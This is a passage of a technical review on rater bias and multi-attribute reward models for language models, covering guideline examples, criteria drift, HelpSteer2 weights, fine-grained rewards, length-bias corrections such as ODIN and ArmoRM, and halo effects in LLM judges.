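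The participants were writing questions, not rating responses, so the findings apply only partly to raters. A writer can copy an example's form without thinking, whereas a rater has to infer a rule from the scores, such as "short answers are better", and apply it to responses that may look nothing like the example. But raters probably also treat a handful of examples as evidence of what the project wants, including features that the author never meant to recommend. A simple test would be to remove HelpSteer2's one-word example for half the raters and check whether their helpfulness scores for short answers fall.

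Parmar and colleagues also show why ordinary validation might miss the problem. The pattern was about as common in the test questions as in the training questions, because the same instructions had produced both. Smaller models trained on a full dataset scored an average of 56.4 on test questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. A single test score doesn't show that gap, and held-out ratings can fail to reveal a slant in the guidelines in the same way.

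Having more examples is not enough by itself, since the datasets that amplified their patterns had relatively many. Parmar and colleagues recommend making the examples diverse, for instance by including a large number of them, rephrasing them with a language model, or showing each person a different random sample from a varied pool. For ratings, random samples would turn part of the shared tilt into independent rater noise. Suppose that each set of examples shifts scores by its own amount, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ across the possible sets. If all $n$ raters see the same set, the expected squared error is

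$$m^2 + s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If each rater sees a randomly drawn set, it is

$$m^2 + \frac{s^2+\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $m = 0.2$, $s = 0.4$, $\sigma = 1$ and five raters, the error falls from 0.40 to 0.27. The $m^2$ term is the same in both cases, so a pool in which nearly all the examples favour short answers would still bias the average. Drawing the examples at random also makes raters disagree more, so a project that judges its guidelines by inter-rater agreement would tend to reject this improvement.

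### Criteria chosen to suit a candidate

A shared bias can also affect which criteria raters choose and how much weight they give each one. The best-known experiments on this are about hiring. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) had people evaluate a male or a female applicant for police chief, who was either streetwise or had more formal education. Evaluators tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had, though they did not rate his qualities more highly than the woman's. For example, education mattered more to them when the man was educated than when he was not.

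In rubric terms, the bias was entirely in the attribute weights, not the attribute scores, so an audit of the separate ratings would have found nothing wrong. A developer could make the same mistake by reading two models' answers, coming to prefer one, and then deciding that users really need detail (or brevity).

Uhlmann and Cohen also found that the discrimination disappeared when evaluators had to commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. This supports rubrics, because a written list of criteria with weights fixed in advance is the same kind of commitment. Raters who give only an overall preference can change their criteria from one response to the next.

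However, a larger replication did not reproduce the original bias. Male evaluators favoured female applicants overall, and the applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Evaluators who considered themselves highly objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women. The replication did not retest the effect of commitment. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people can adjust criteria to favour some applicants than that they reliably do so, and the direction of the bias may depend on the period and the participants.

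An experiment by Ebersole also supports committing to criteria early. People read about research comparing day care with care at home, and they tended to reject the method of any study whose results contradicted their beliefs. But those who had first said which research method they considered more valid did not show this bias.

Committing to a criterion prevents people from adjusting it later, but doesn't make it a good one. If a rubric's author believes that thorough answers are long, and fixes the definition of correctness in advance, raters who use the rubric will apply that belief consistently to every response.

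### Criteria that change during grading

Fixing the criteria early has a drawback, because people often do not know what they want until they have seen some responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine software practitioners using a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's outputs. The researchers provided the task, which was to extract the names of entities from 100 tweets. Participants could accept suggested criteria, write their own, or first grade some outputs as good or bad.

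Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, started with the rule that every extracted entity had to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another rule concerned hashtags, and one participant said of it, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift.

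Some of this drift is learning, since a rubric written before anyone has looked at the responses will omit attributes, and grading is a good way to discover them. The change to the proper-noun rule is more worrying, because participants relaxed the rule to fit what the model usually produced. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or just got used to the errors. This was an observational study with no comparison group, so it can't separate these explanations or show how common drift would be among paid raters with fixed guidelines.

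Freezing the criteria does not stop drift if raters privately reinterpret them. Freezing them can also make raters less sincere. One participant twice graded an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad. That would make the ratings more consistent but a less accurate record of the person's judgement.

The findings on commitment and drift are compatible if the developer separates revising the rubric from scoring with it. The rubric's writers could revise it freely while grading a pilot sample with the models' names hidden. They would then fix the definitions and weights, and raters would score a fresh set of responses using only that version. Hiding the models' names resembles hiding the applicant's gender in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment, but it protects less against bias about length or tone, which remain visible in the responses. A writer who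 prefers long answers could still write that preference into the rubric during the pilot.

### Randomly assigning raters to rubric versions

None of these experiments measures the shared tilt in an attribute rubric for AI responses, but together they suggest how to run the randomised comparison of guidelines described earlier. A developer would assign each rater to one version of the rubric at random and have every group score the same responses. Each rater should see only one version, since someone who has learned both may carry habits from one to the other. Useful changes to test include:

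- Defining correctness with and without completeness, to see how much credit for length comes from the definition.
- Including or removing a worked example that favours short answers.
- Placing the attributes on one screen or on separate screens.
- Asking some raters only for an overall preference, to see whether scoring attributes changes it.

Subtracting one group's average score for a response from the other group's cancels out the response's true quality, so the developer doesn't need to know it. The result is the difference between the two groups' biases, plus noise.

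Two groups using the same rubric would still differ somewhat, so the design needs a baseline. Kern's experiment had no baseline for its comparison of labels. The majority labels for hate speech agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60 between layouts, but with three annotators per tweet, two panels using the same layout would also have disagreed. *LLMAdBench* split each group into random halves, which shows how much disagreement to expect from noise alone.

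The number of raters matters as much as the number of responses. Suppose that 500 responses each get three ratings under both versions, that the noise in a single rating is one point, and that length has a standard deviation of one unit. Raters with the same rubric may also differ in how much credit they give per unit of length, say with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With $R$ raters in each group, the standard error of the difference in credit for length is roughly

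$$\sqrt{\frac{2/3}{500} + \frac{2 \times 0.2^2}{R}}.$$

With nine raters per group, this is 0.10, so a real difference of 0.2 points would be barely detectable. With a hundred raters per group, it is about 0.05. Adding responses reduces only the first term, which is already small. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, so a project of that size could easily run such a test on a small part of its data.

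The design can also help show whether a tilt can be controlled. If the two versions produce different correctness scores, the developer can try to find attribute weights that bring the resulting rewards back into agreement, and then check those weights on other responses. If that fails, the choice of definition has changed the reward in a way the weights cannot undo. Training a reward model on each group's ratings, as Kern and colleagues did with BERT, would show whether the difference persists after training.

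A bias that both versions share cancels out of the comparison between their ratings, as does the true quality. If neither version mentions confident tone and it sways all the raters, the two groups will agree. Finding such a bias still requires expert checks or edited responses.

No published experiment appears to have used this design on human ratings of AI responses, although companies may have run some privately. *AIR* (2025) compares scoring methods for preference data in controlled experiments, but its annotators are language models. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including reworded versions of the same items in preference datasets to identify people whose answers are unstable. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But raters who faithfully apply slanted guidelines can be perfectly stable, so an experiment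 has to vary the guidelines too.

A developer can run this experiment most easily when it is already revising its guidelines. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, but NVIDIA changed too much else for anyone to tell how much the new guidelines contributed. It could have isolated their effect by having one group of raters score a few hundred responses under the old guidelines and another group score the same responses under the new ones.

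## Training results: how much control separate rewards give

Training experiments can test whether changing one attribute's weight changes only the matching behaviour. The most detailed ones date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so the sizes of their effects are mainly of historical interest. But some interactions between the weights follow from how the reward is calculated and should still apply.

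### Three reward models for one answer

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error that their workers had marked in answers to ambiguous factual questions:

- The relevance model checks each sub-sentence, meaning a stretch of text that ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of a sentence. It gives −1 if it predicts that the sub-sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and +1 otherwise.
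- The factuality model does the same for each whole sentence, checking it against the supplied passages.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. It learned from pairs of answers in which one left out less information than the other.

The language model, T5-large, first learned from 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then marked errors in its answers to further questions, and the researchers trained the reward models on about 2,800 of these marked answers. Finally, T5 wrote new answers, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely. Leaving aside technical details such as discounting, the total reward for an answer was

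$$R = w_1 \sum_{\text{sub-sentences}} r_{\text{rel}} + w_2 \sum_{\text{sentences}} r_{\text{fact}} + w_3\, r_{\text{comp}} - \text{penalty for drift}.$$

The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The relevance and factuality rewards came at the end of each sub-sentence or sentence being scored, so training could reinforce specific parts of an answer. Ordinary RLHF gives one reward at the end of the whole answer.

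### Changing one weight changed several behaviours

Wu and colleagues then trained three versions of the model that differed only in the relevance weight. The table shows how many sub-sentences and sentences passed the relevance and factuality models, along with the average completeness score and length.

| Relevance weight | Relevant | Factual | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
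| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made the answers 46% longer, although length was not one of the rewards. A developer could use this to suit users who want shorter or longer answers, as Wu and colleagues suggest. But the weight affected more than relevance. The longer answers were also more factual and more complete, because they included more material from the passages. The scores in the table come from the same reward models that guided the training, so they mainly show that training increased the rewards T5 received. The researchers also read 30 examples, and 24 of them fitted the pattern.

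Part of the effect on length comes from summing rewards over sentences. For example, a true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences earns 0.5 for factuality and loses twice the relevance weight. With a relevance weight of 0.4, adding the sentence lowers the total reward by 0.3, but with a weight of 0.2 it raises the total by 0.1. Such padding increases the reward once the relevance weight falls below 0.25. This calculation ignores the completeness reward and the drift penalty, so the real threshold will differ. Still, because every additional true sentence earns its own credit, the reward can encourage length even if no rater prefers it. Averaging over sentences would remove this incentive, but a single safe sentence could then earn full marks for factuality.

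Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. With all three rewards, the model's answers to the development questions had an average length of 102. Without the relevance reward, the average rose to 179, and the model copied much of its text from the passages. Its completeness score nearly tripled, but the share of relevant sub-sentences fell from 52% to 25%. Without the factuality reward, the average length was 78, and the model answered directly but made up many facts. Without the completeness reward, the answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information. In each case, the quality that was no longer rewarded got worse, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of incomplete objectives predicts.

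The rewards also competed while all three were in use. The relevance reward rose for the first 250 training steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that relevance and completeness can conflict, since background information may complete an answer or distract from it. Raters and the people who write their guidelines have to decide which it does. The relevance model agreed with the workers on 69.6% of sub-sentences, and all 20 disagreements in a sample concerned background information. The developer can set how strongly to penalize irrelevance, but a bias that raters share about what counts as irrelevant would still determine which sentences are penalized.

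### The comparison with preference training

Workers also compared this model's answers with those of a T5 model trained on overall preferences. They judged the model with separate rewards better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in 45%. If the comparison covered all 200 questions in the human evaluation, that is 61 wins and 49 losses. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of better overall quality. The result was clearer on completeness, with 19.5% wins and 9.5% losses. Preference training reduced factual errors relative to the initial model but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.

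The two methods differed in the timing of rewards as well as the number of attributes, because the preference-trained model received its reward only at the end of each answer. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that timing matters. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using a single automated toxicity score. Giving the reward after every sentence reduced the toxicity measure to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the reward came at the end, and also made the text more fluent. Both versions used only one attribute, so separating attributes could not have caused the improvement. To isolate the effect of separate attributes on question answering, a developer could give all three scores only at the end of the answer and compare the result with preference training.

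Separate judgements appeared easier to learn. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the preference model predicted workers' overall choices in only 57.2%, where guessing would get 50%. This helps training, but a reward model can also learn a consistent bias more easily than a noisy judgement.

### Five scores and weights chosen by benchmark

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models use one network instead of three. A language model reads the prompt and response, and a final linear layer converts its internal representation of the last token into five numbers, one for each attribute. Training minimises the squared differences between these numbers and the human scores. For the version based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Wang and colleagues combined the scores as

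$$R = 0.65\,h + 0.8\,c + 0.45\,k + 0.55\,x - 0.4\,v,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness, $c$ correctness, $k$ coherence, $x$ complexity and $v$ verbosity. For their 340-billion-parameter model the weights were 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33.

They found these weights by searching in steps of 0.01 for the best score on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it ranks the better response higher, averaged over four categories. The conference version of the paper gives all five weights, while the first version gives only those for helpfulness (0.65), correctness (0.8) and coherence (0.45). According to both versions, they used only these three weights to train language models by reinforcement learning, so the training reward left out the benchmark formula's bonus for complexity and penalty for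 verbosity.

Wang and colleagues chose the weights on the same benchmark they used to report the result, so the score is too optimistic, though probably only slightly. For the larger model, searching in steps of 0.1 lowered the score by 0.1 points, and using whole numbers lowered it by 0.2, or about six of the 2,985 comparisons. This resembles Dawes's finding that rough weights often work nearly as well as precise ones. It also means the benchmark barely distinguishes between quite different sets of weights. The 70-billion-parameter model has more than twice the helpfulness weight of the 340-billion one, perhaps because helpfulness and correctness are so highly correlated in HelpSteer2 that the search could move weight between them with little effect on the score. The weights are therefore poor evidence of how much each attribute matters to users.

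Some choices of weights affect which responses win. The complexity scale was meant to be descriptive, but under the 70-billion-parameter model's attribute weights, two extra points of complexity add 1.1 points to the reward. A response would need about three quarters of a point more on both helpfulness and correctness to match that. If the people who labelled RewardBench tended to prefer expert-sounding responses, choosing the weights that score best on it would build that preference into the reward.

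RewardBench has biases of its own. Its Chat-Hard category compares good responses with slightly better ones, and GPT-4 decided which response was better in some of these comparisons. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared their best 2024 reward model with one whose training data apparently included GPT-4 judgements. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the parts labelled by humans, but NVIDIA's model scored 10.8 to 19.2 points lower on the parts labelled by GPT-4. Tuning weights on this benchmark would partly fit them to GPT-4's preferences.

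By 2025, Wang and colleagues considered RewardBench "no longer relevant" for evaluating the best reward models. The top scores exceeded 95%, and some comparisons contained accidental clues to the correct response. In the mathematics tasks, for example, correct responses put their answers in a box, while incorrect ones put theirs after the heading "Answer". A developer who chooses weights by benchmark score still controls the formula, but lets the benchmark's creators decide what to reward.

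### What the HelpSteer2 language models did

The language models offer limited evidence on control, because Wang and colleagues did not train several versions with different attribute weights. The reward had no verbosity term, and the average response length barely changed, from 1,514 characters before reinforcement learning to 1,497 afterwards. The three remaining attributes may have given little credit for length, but the short training (64 steps) and the penalty for drift could also explain the result.

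The result for truthfulness was less encouraging. Although correctness had the largest weight in the reward, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. The score rose to 63.2% for a model trained by another method, which favoured the response with the higher helpfulness rating in each pair. Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning harmed the model's handling of multiple-choice questions, which were rare in the training prompts. If so, the correctness ratings may have been sound, but giving an attribute the highest weight still does not guarantee improvement in every behaviour its name suggests.

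SteerLM gives more direct control because the user requests a level for each attribute rather than relying on one fixed reward. However, the original method did not explicitly make responses match the requested levels. Wang and colleagues therefore added a training stage in which the reward model scores several responses and the language model is trained to favour those that fit the request. They used a single set of targets, with complexity and verbosity at 2 and the other three attributes at 4, and reported that this worked better than setting all five to 4. A fuller test would vary the requested verbosity while holding the other targets fixed, then check whether length changed while correctness stayed the same.

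### Training on helpfulness alone

In the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether the additional attributes helped at all. They trained one reward model on all five attributes and another only on the helpfulness ratings, starting from the same Llama 3.1 model. The RewardBench scores were as follows:

| Category | Five attributes | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 92.4 | 93.0 |
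| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |

The simpler model did better in every category except Chat-Hard. This is evidence against the idea that training on separate attributes makes a reward model more accurate, but the differences are small. With 2,985 comparisons, a score near 93% has a sampling error of about half a point, and the error is larger for Chat-Hard, which has only some of those comparisons. The other four attributes seem to have made little difference to accuracy, which is not surprising because correctness and helpfulness nearly coincide in this dataset.

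This result does not necessarily contradict the earlier HelpSteer2 result, in which using helpfulness alone lowered the 340-billion-parameter model's score by 1.0 point. The earlier model had learned to predict all five attributes, and the researchers then ignored four of its outputs. The later model learned to predict only helpfulness. Wang and colleagues point out that training on one attribute avoids conflicts between objectives and the need to choose weights.

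Attribute ratings may still be useful despite this result. The raters scored all five attributes in both cases, so the rubric may have influenced even the helpfulness-only model. The benchmark also measures how accurately a model ranks responses, not how much control a developer has over the reward. If the reward turns out to favour expert-sounding language, a developer with five scores can inspect them and adjust their weights, even if the ranking is no more accurate. A single helpfulness score doesn't allow this.

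### Overall preferences with written reasons

Wang and colleagues trained the best reward model in the HelpSteer2-Preference paper first on helpfulness scores and then on overall preferences, taking into account how strongly raters preferred one response. It scored 93.7, or 94.1 after a further adjustment to its parameters. HelpSteer3-Preference contains only overall preferences. Three to five raters compared each pair of responses on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choices in one or two sentences.

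Written reasons can cover qualities that the attributes leave out, but they are harder to turn into a reward. On the earlier dataset, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification before choosing a response, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when it learned only to name the better response. They caution that the experiment used about 6,600 tasks and free-form explanations, so a larger or more structured set of reasons might work better.

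Wang and colleagues had more success in 2025 with reward models that write their own critique before scoring a response. The models raised the best result on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, from 82.4% to 84.2%. Training rewarded critiques for leading to the right verdict, not for imitating human reasons. The models need more than a hundred times as much computation for each judgement, which is a drawback for reinforcement learning.

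Length remained a serious problem for one of the conventional reward models. RM-Bench includes concise and verbose versions of correct and incorrect responses. The model trained on the general, scientific and programming data in HelpSteer3-Preference scored a concise correct response above a concise incorrect one in 84.6% of cases, but above a verbose incorrect one in only 59.8%. For the model trained on the multilingual data, the drop was much smaller, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The guidelines' instruction about verbosity therefore did not prevent length from affecting the trained reward. The cause of the difference between the models is hard to identify because the two datasets had different prompts, responses, raters and vendors.

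A reward model trained only on the programming comparisons was right 94.0% of the time when the correct response had the advantage in length or formatting, but only 52.2% of the time when the incorrect response did. Wang and colleagues link its weak results on programming benchmarks to the guidelines, which asked raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. Programmers may want all of these, but because the overall preference already combines them, the developer cannot reduce the weight of comments and style without new ratings or some other correction.

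### Subtracting a verbosity score

The reward model ArmoRM tries to correct for verbosity after training. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, a separate group from the NVIDIA one, describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They trained it to predict 19 attributes from eight datasets, including the five HelpSteer attributes. A small second network sets the attribute weights based on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

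Most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity. Because the weights cannot be negative, the second network had no way to penalise length. The researchers therefore corrected each score $r_i$ before combining them:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

Each attribute has its own $\lambda_i$, chosen so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset called UltraFeedback. The correction therefore adjusts when the weights change, so raising the weight on correctness doesn't bring back a length bias, as it did in the case described earlier.

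ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, including some older test sets, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary preference model based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. But the published comparison does not isolate the effect of the verbosity correction, because ArmoRM also had different training data and weights that depended on the prompt, either of which could explain the improvement.

The prompt-dependent weights can also undo the correction. Suppose one attribute rises by 0.2 per unit of verbosity on programming prompts and falls by 0.2 on summaries, while another does the reverse. With equal numbers of each type of prompt, neither attribute is correlated with verbosity overall. But if the second network uses the first attribute for programming and the other for summaries, the final reward rises by 0.2 per unit of verbosity on both. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained this network on overall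 preferences, so a length bias in those preferences would encourage it to choose weights this way. Measuring the correlation between the final reward and verbosity separately for each type of prompt would reveal the problem.

### Discarding a length score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, took a different approach that does not require attribute ratings. Their reward model has one output for quality and another for length. The sum of the two has to predict which response raters preferred, while an additional term in the training objective pushes the two outputs apart:

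$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L).$$

Here $\rho$ is a correlation and $L$ is the number of tokens in the response. Minimising this expression makes the quality score $r_Q$ uncorrelated with length and the length score $r_L$ strongly correlated with it. A further term pushes the outputs to use different features of the response. When reinforcement learning begins, the developer discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score.

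In effect, the method separates the preference into a part that length can explain and a part that it cannot, then gives the length part a weight of zero. On preferences from the OpenAssistant dataset, it reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.422 to 0.008. Accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. The split by length shows where it changed:

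| Response that raters preferred | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter one | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Out of every 100 pairs, ODIN therefore got about three fewer right where the longer response won and two more right where the shorter one won.

Chen and colleagues also compared language models whose answers had similar average lengths. Eight college students preferred the answers from models trained with ODIN to those from models trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. Because the average lengths were similar, this is good evidence that ODIN can improve answers without making them longer. It does not show whether a model trained with ODIN writes enough when a question needs a long answer, and the students' guidelines asked them to consider "Efficiency and Brevity",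 among other things.

### Whether the corrections also remove credit for useful detail

Both methods aim for zero correlation with length, as if quality were unrelated to it. Suppose raters add an undeserved 0.3 points per unit of length, and true quality rises by 0.2 per unit on average because longer answers contain more useful information. Ratings then rise by 0.5 per unit. A method that removes the whole correlation subtracts all 0.5, including the 0.2 that reflects true quality.

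Subtracting too much for length can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose a full answer has quality 2.6 and length 3, a partial answer has quality 2.3 and length 1, and raters add an undeserved 0.3 per unit of length. The ratings are then 3.5 and 2.6, which correctly rank the full answer higher. Subtracting 0.5 per unit of length changes the scores to 2.0 and 2.1, which puts the partial answer ahead. Subtracting only 0.3 per unit would keep the right order, but that number cannot be determined from ratings alone, as with the leak in correctness scores.

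*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another correction, raises this concern about its own goal. People often prefer thorough explanations with supporting evidence, which tend to be longer, and some users ask for detail. The paper therefore leaves open whether the true correlation between length and preference is zero.

ODIN's accuracy figures fit either interpretation. The long responses it stopped favouring may include some that were padded and some that may have been better because they were more complete. Raters' choices can't distinguish these cases, but experts could by checking the pairs on which ODIN and the ordinary reward model disagree.

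ODIN also favors longer responses more than its near-zero correlation with length implies. Based on the table, it appears to have picked the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the raters. This is possible because the correlation is measured across many prompts, while each test pair compares two responses to the same prompt. ODIN might be rewarding real content that makes an answer longer, or it might still have a length bias within prompts.

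### Length bias in newer reward models

Later corrections have not eliminated the association between reward and length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best of several methods still had a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length on RM-Bench. Some of that correlation could reflect differences between prompts rather than unfair comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but it is far above the near-zero correlation Chen and colleagues reported on their own data. A correction that works on one set of responses may not work on another. Chen and colleagues warn that the relationship between reward and length can change during training, as the language model starts writing different kinds of responses.

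Researchers were still using ArmoRM as an example of a multi-attribute reward model in 2025 and 2026. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes training a small Llama model on mixtures of two ArmoRM attributes and evaluating it on five, including three not used in training. This is useful for finding side effects on attributes the developer did not weight. But ArmoRM supplies both the training reward and the test scores, so a bias shared by its outputs could look like an improvement.

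*reward-lens* (2026) compared where preferences form inside ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, a reward model with a single score. For pairs of responses that differed in one quality, it measured how far through each network half of the final preference had appeared. In Skywork, this happened about 90% of the way through, whatever the quality. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average but much less consistently, and earliest for correctness. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multiple attributes. However, ArmoRM's designers took its main network from an ordinary preference model and froze it while training the attribute outputs, so the network's earlier training could also contribute. The timing doesn't show whether the attribute scores are free of each other's biases.

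Overcorrection for verbosity may now be a problem too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length-related biases in every reward model it tested, but their direction and size varied. An older model preferred verbose correct answers to incorrect ones at a high rate, but did no better than chance when both answers had their original lengths. The developers of newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbosity. For these models, the paper aims to raise accuracy on verbose correct answers to the level for concise correct ones, which suggests that some of them now penalise correct answers for being long. A developer who sets a negative weight on verbosity should therefore test it on both padded wrong answers and long answers with useful detail.

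## Experiments with AI models as attribute raters

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate responses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that model judges now apply rubrics both in benchmarks and as a source of reward in training. Shared bias is a bigger problem with a single judge. In a panel of people, a rater who is unusually impressed by neat formatting mostly adds independent noise, because the others don't have the same habit. When one model applies one rubric to every response, its habits affect every score, and the developer has no other rater whose disagreement could reveal them.

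Running the same judge again does little to help. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on five criteria, for a total of up to 1,000 points. The judges added three kinds of variation to the scores:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are harsher than others | 4,048 |
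| Judges differ on particular essays or prompts | 3,716 |
| One judge's scores for the same essay vary between calls | 1,877 |

Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Averaging repeated calls to one judge reduces only the last figure, so even unlimited calls would leave about four fifths of the total.

Uniform harshness cancels in comparisons, but a judge may also use only part of the scale. If it uses half the proper range for correctness, correctness gets half its intended weight in the reward. Compared with human raters, the judges were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones in two of four sets of English essays, and more generous to strong essays than to weak ones in another. Harshness also may not cancel if the judge changes partway through a dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, so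 a developer who upgraded halfway through would give the earlier responses a large unearned advantage.

### Attribute scores that rise and fall together

Early model judges hardly separated some attributes. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to score the SummEval summaries on all four attributes in a single output, with coherence first and consistency second. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, so they carried almost the same information. Human experts' scores correlated at 0.315, though the experts gave most summaries high marks for consistency, which limits how strongly their scores could correlate.

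Stureborg and colleagues attribute this correlation between scores to anchoring, in which an earlier score pulls later ones towards it. A language model generates each part of its output from everything before it, including earlier scores. But a general impression of the summary could produce the same correlation, as the halo effect does in people. The researchers therefore also varied the position of coherence in the list, using GPT-3.5. Its coherence scores had a rank correlation with the experts' of 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, and 0.359 and 0.368 in the last two positions. The decline suggests that earlier scores interfere with later ones, but it is too small to show that anchoring explains most of the correlation between scores.

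GPT-4's scores also tracked how predictable the text was, which was not on the rubric. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily. Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, compared with 5.34 for those it gave a 5. For summaries that the experts gave the same scores, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. Clear writing may be more predictable, but GPT-4's scores for the summaries, unlike the experts', also varied with the perplexity of the original news articles. This looks like leakage from an omitted attribute, and it affected all four scores, so changing their weights would not have removed it.

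*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared each model's answers with a baseline model's answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Their instructions were not to mix the criteria, but most pairs still had rank correlations above 0.93.

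To measure this more formally, Feuer and colleagues built an index of "psychometric validity" from three statistics:

- Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the scores for one criterion are across questions.
- The cross-loading ratio compares how strongly a criterion's scores follow their own underlying factor with how strongly they follow any other. A ratio of 1 means no separation, and the index treats 2 as strong separation.
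- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the typical correlation between two criteria by the typical correlation within each one. Values above 0.85 suggest that the criteria have merged.

The last two apply the same idea as Campbell and Fiske's matrix. Correctness, completeness and style all had an alpha of about 0.90 or more but separated only moderately from other criteria. The high alphas are weak evidence of quality, because alpha rises with the number of questions. If $\bar r$ is the average correlation between scores on two questions, the standardised version is

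$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}.$$

With 500 questions, an average correlation of just 0.02 gives an alpha of 0.91. Like inter-rater agreement, alpha can also be high when the scores share a consistent bias.

It is less clear that model judges are worse than people in this respect. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a rater's scores for different criteria after a statistical model had removed the quality of the essay and the rater's overall harshness. An initial comparison suggested that the judges matched or exceeded trained human raters. However, it used Portuguese essays for the judges and English ones for the people. When both scored the same English essays on the same traits, the result reversed:

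| Essay set | Model judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, because the halo measure depends heavily on how it is calculated. The same human raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people. With AI judges, one judge's halo now affects the whole dataset.

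### Overall verdicts that the criteria do not explain

A rubric might still help if the judge's overall verdict at least followed from its scores on the criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this schematic adherence. They fitted a regression that predicts the overall verdict $o$ from the five criterion scores,

$$o = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1 + \dots + \beta_5 f_5 + \varepsilon,$$

and a second one that also includes squares and products of the scores. Whichever fitted better gave the share of variation in the verdict that the rubric could explain. The rest was as follows:

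| Judge | Unexplained variation in the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These judges date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may do better. The best judge's result was also close to that of the human raters in the first HelpSteer dataset, where the other four attributes left 27% of the variation in helpfulness unexplained. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but human ratings can also show a gap of that size.

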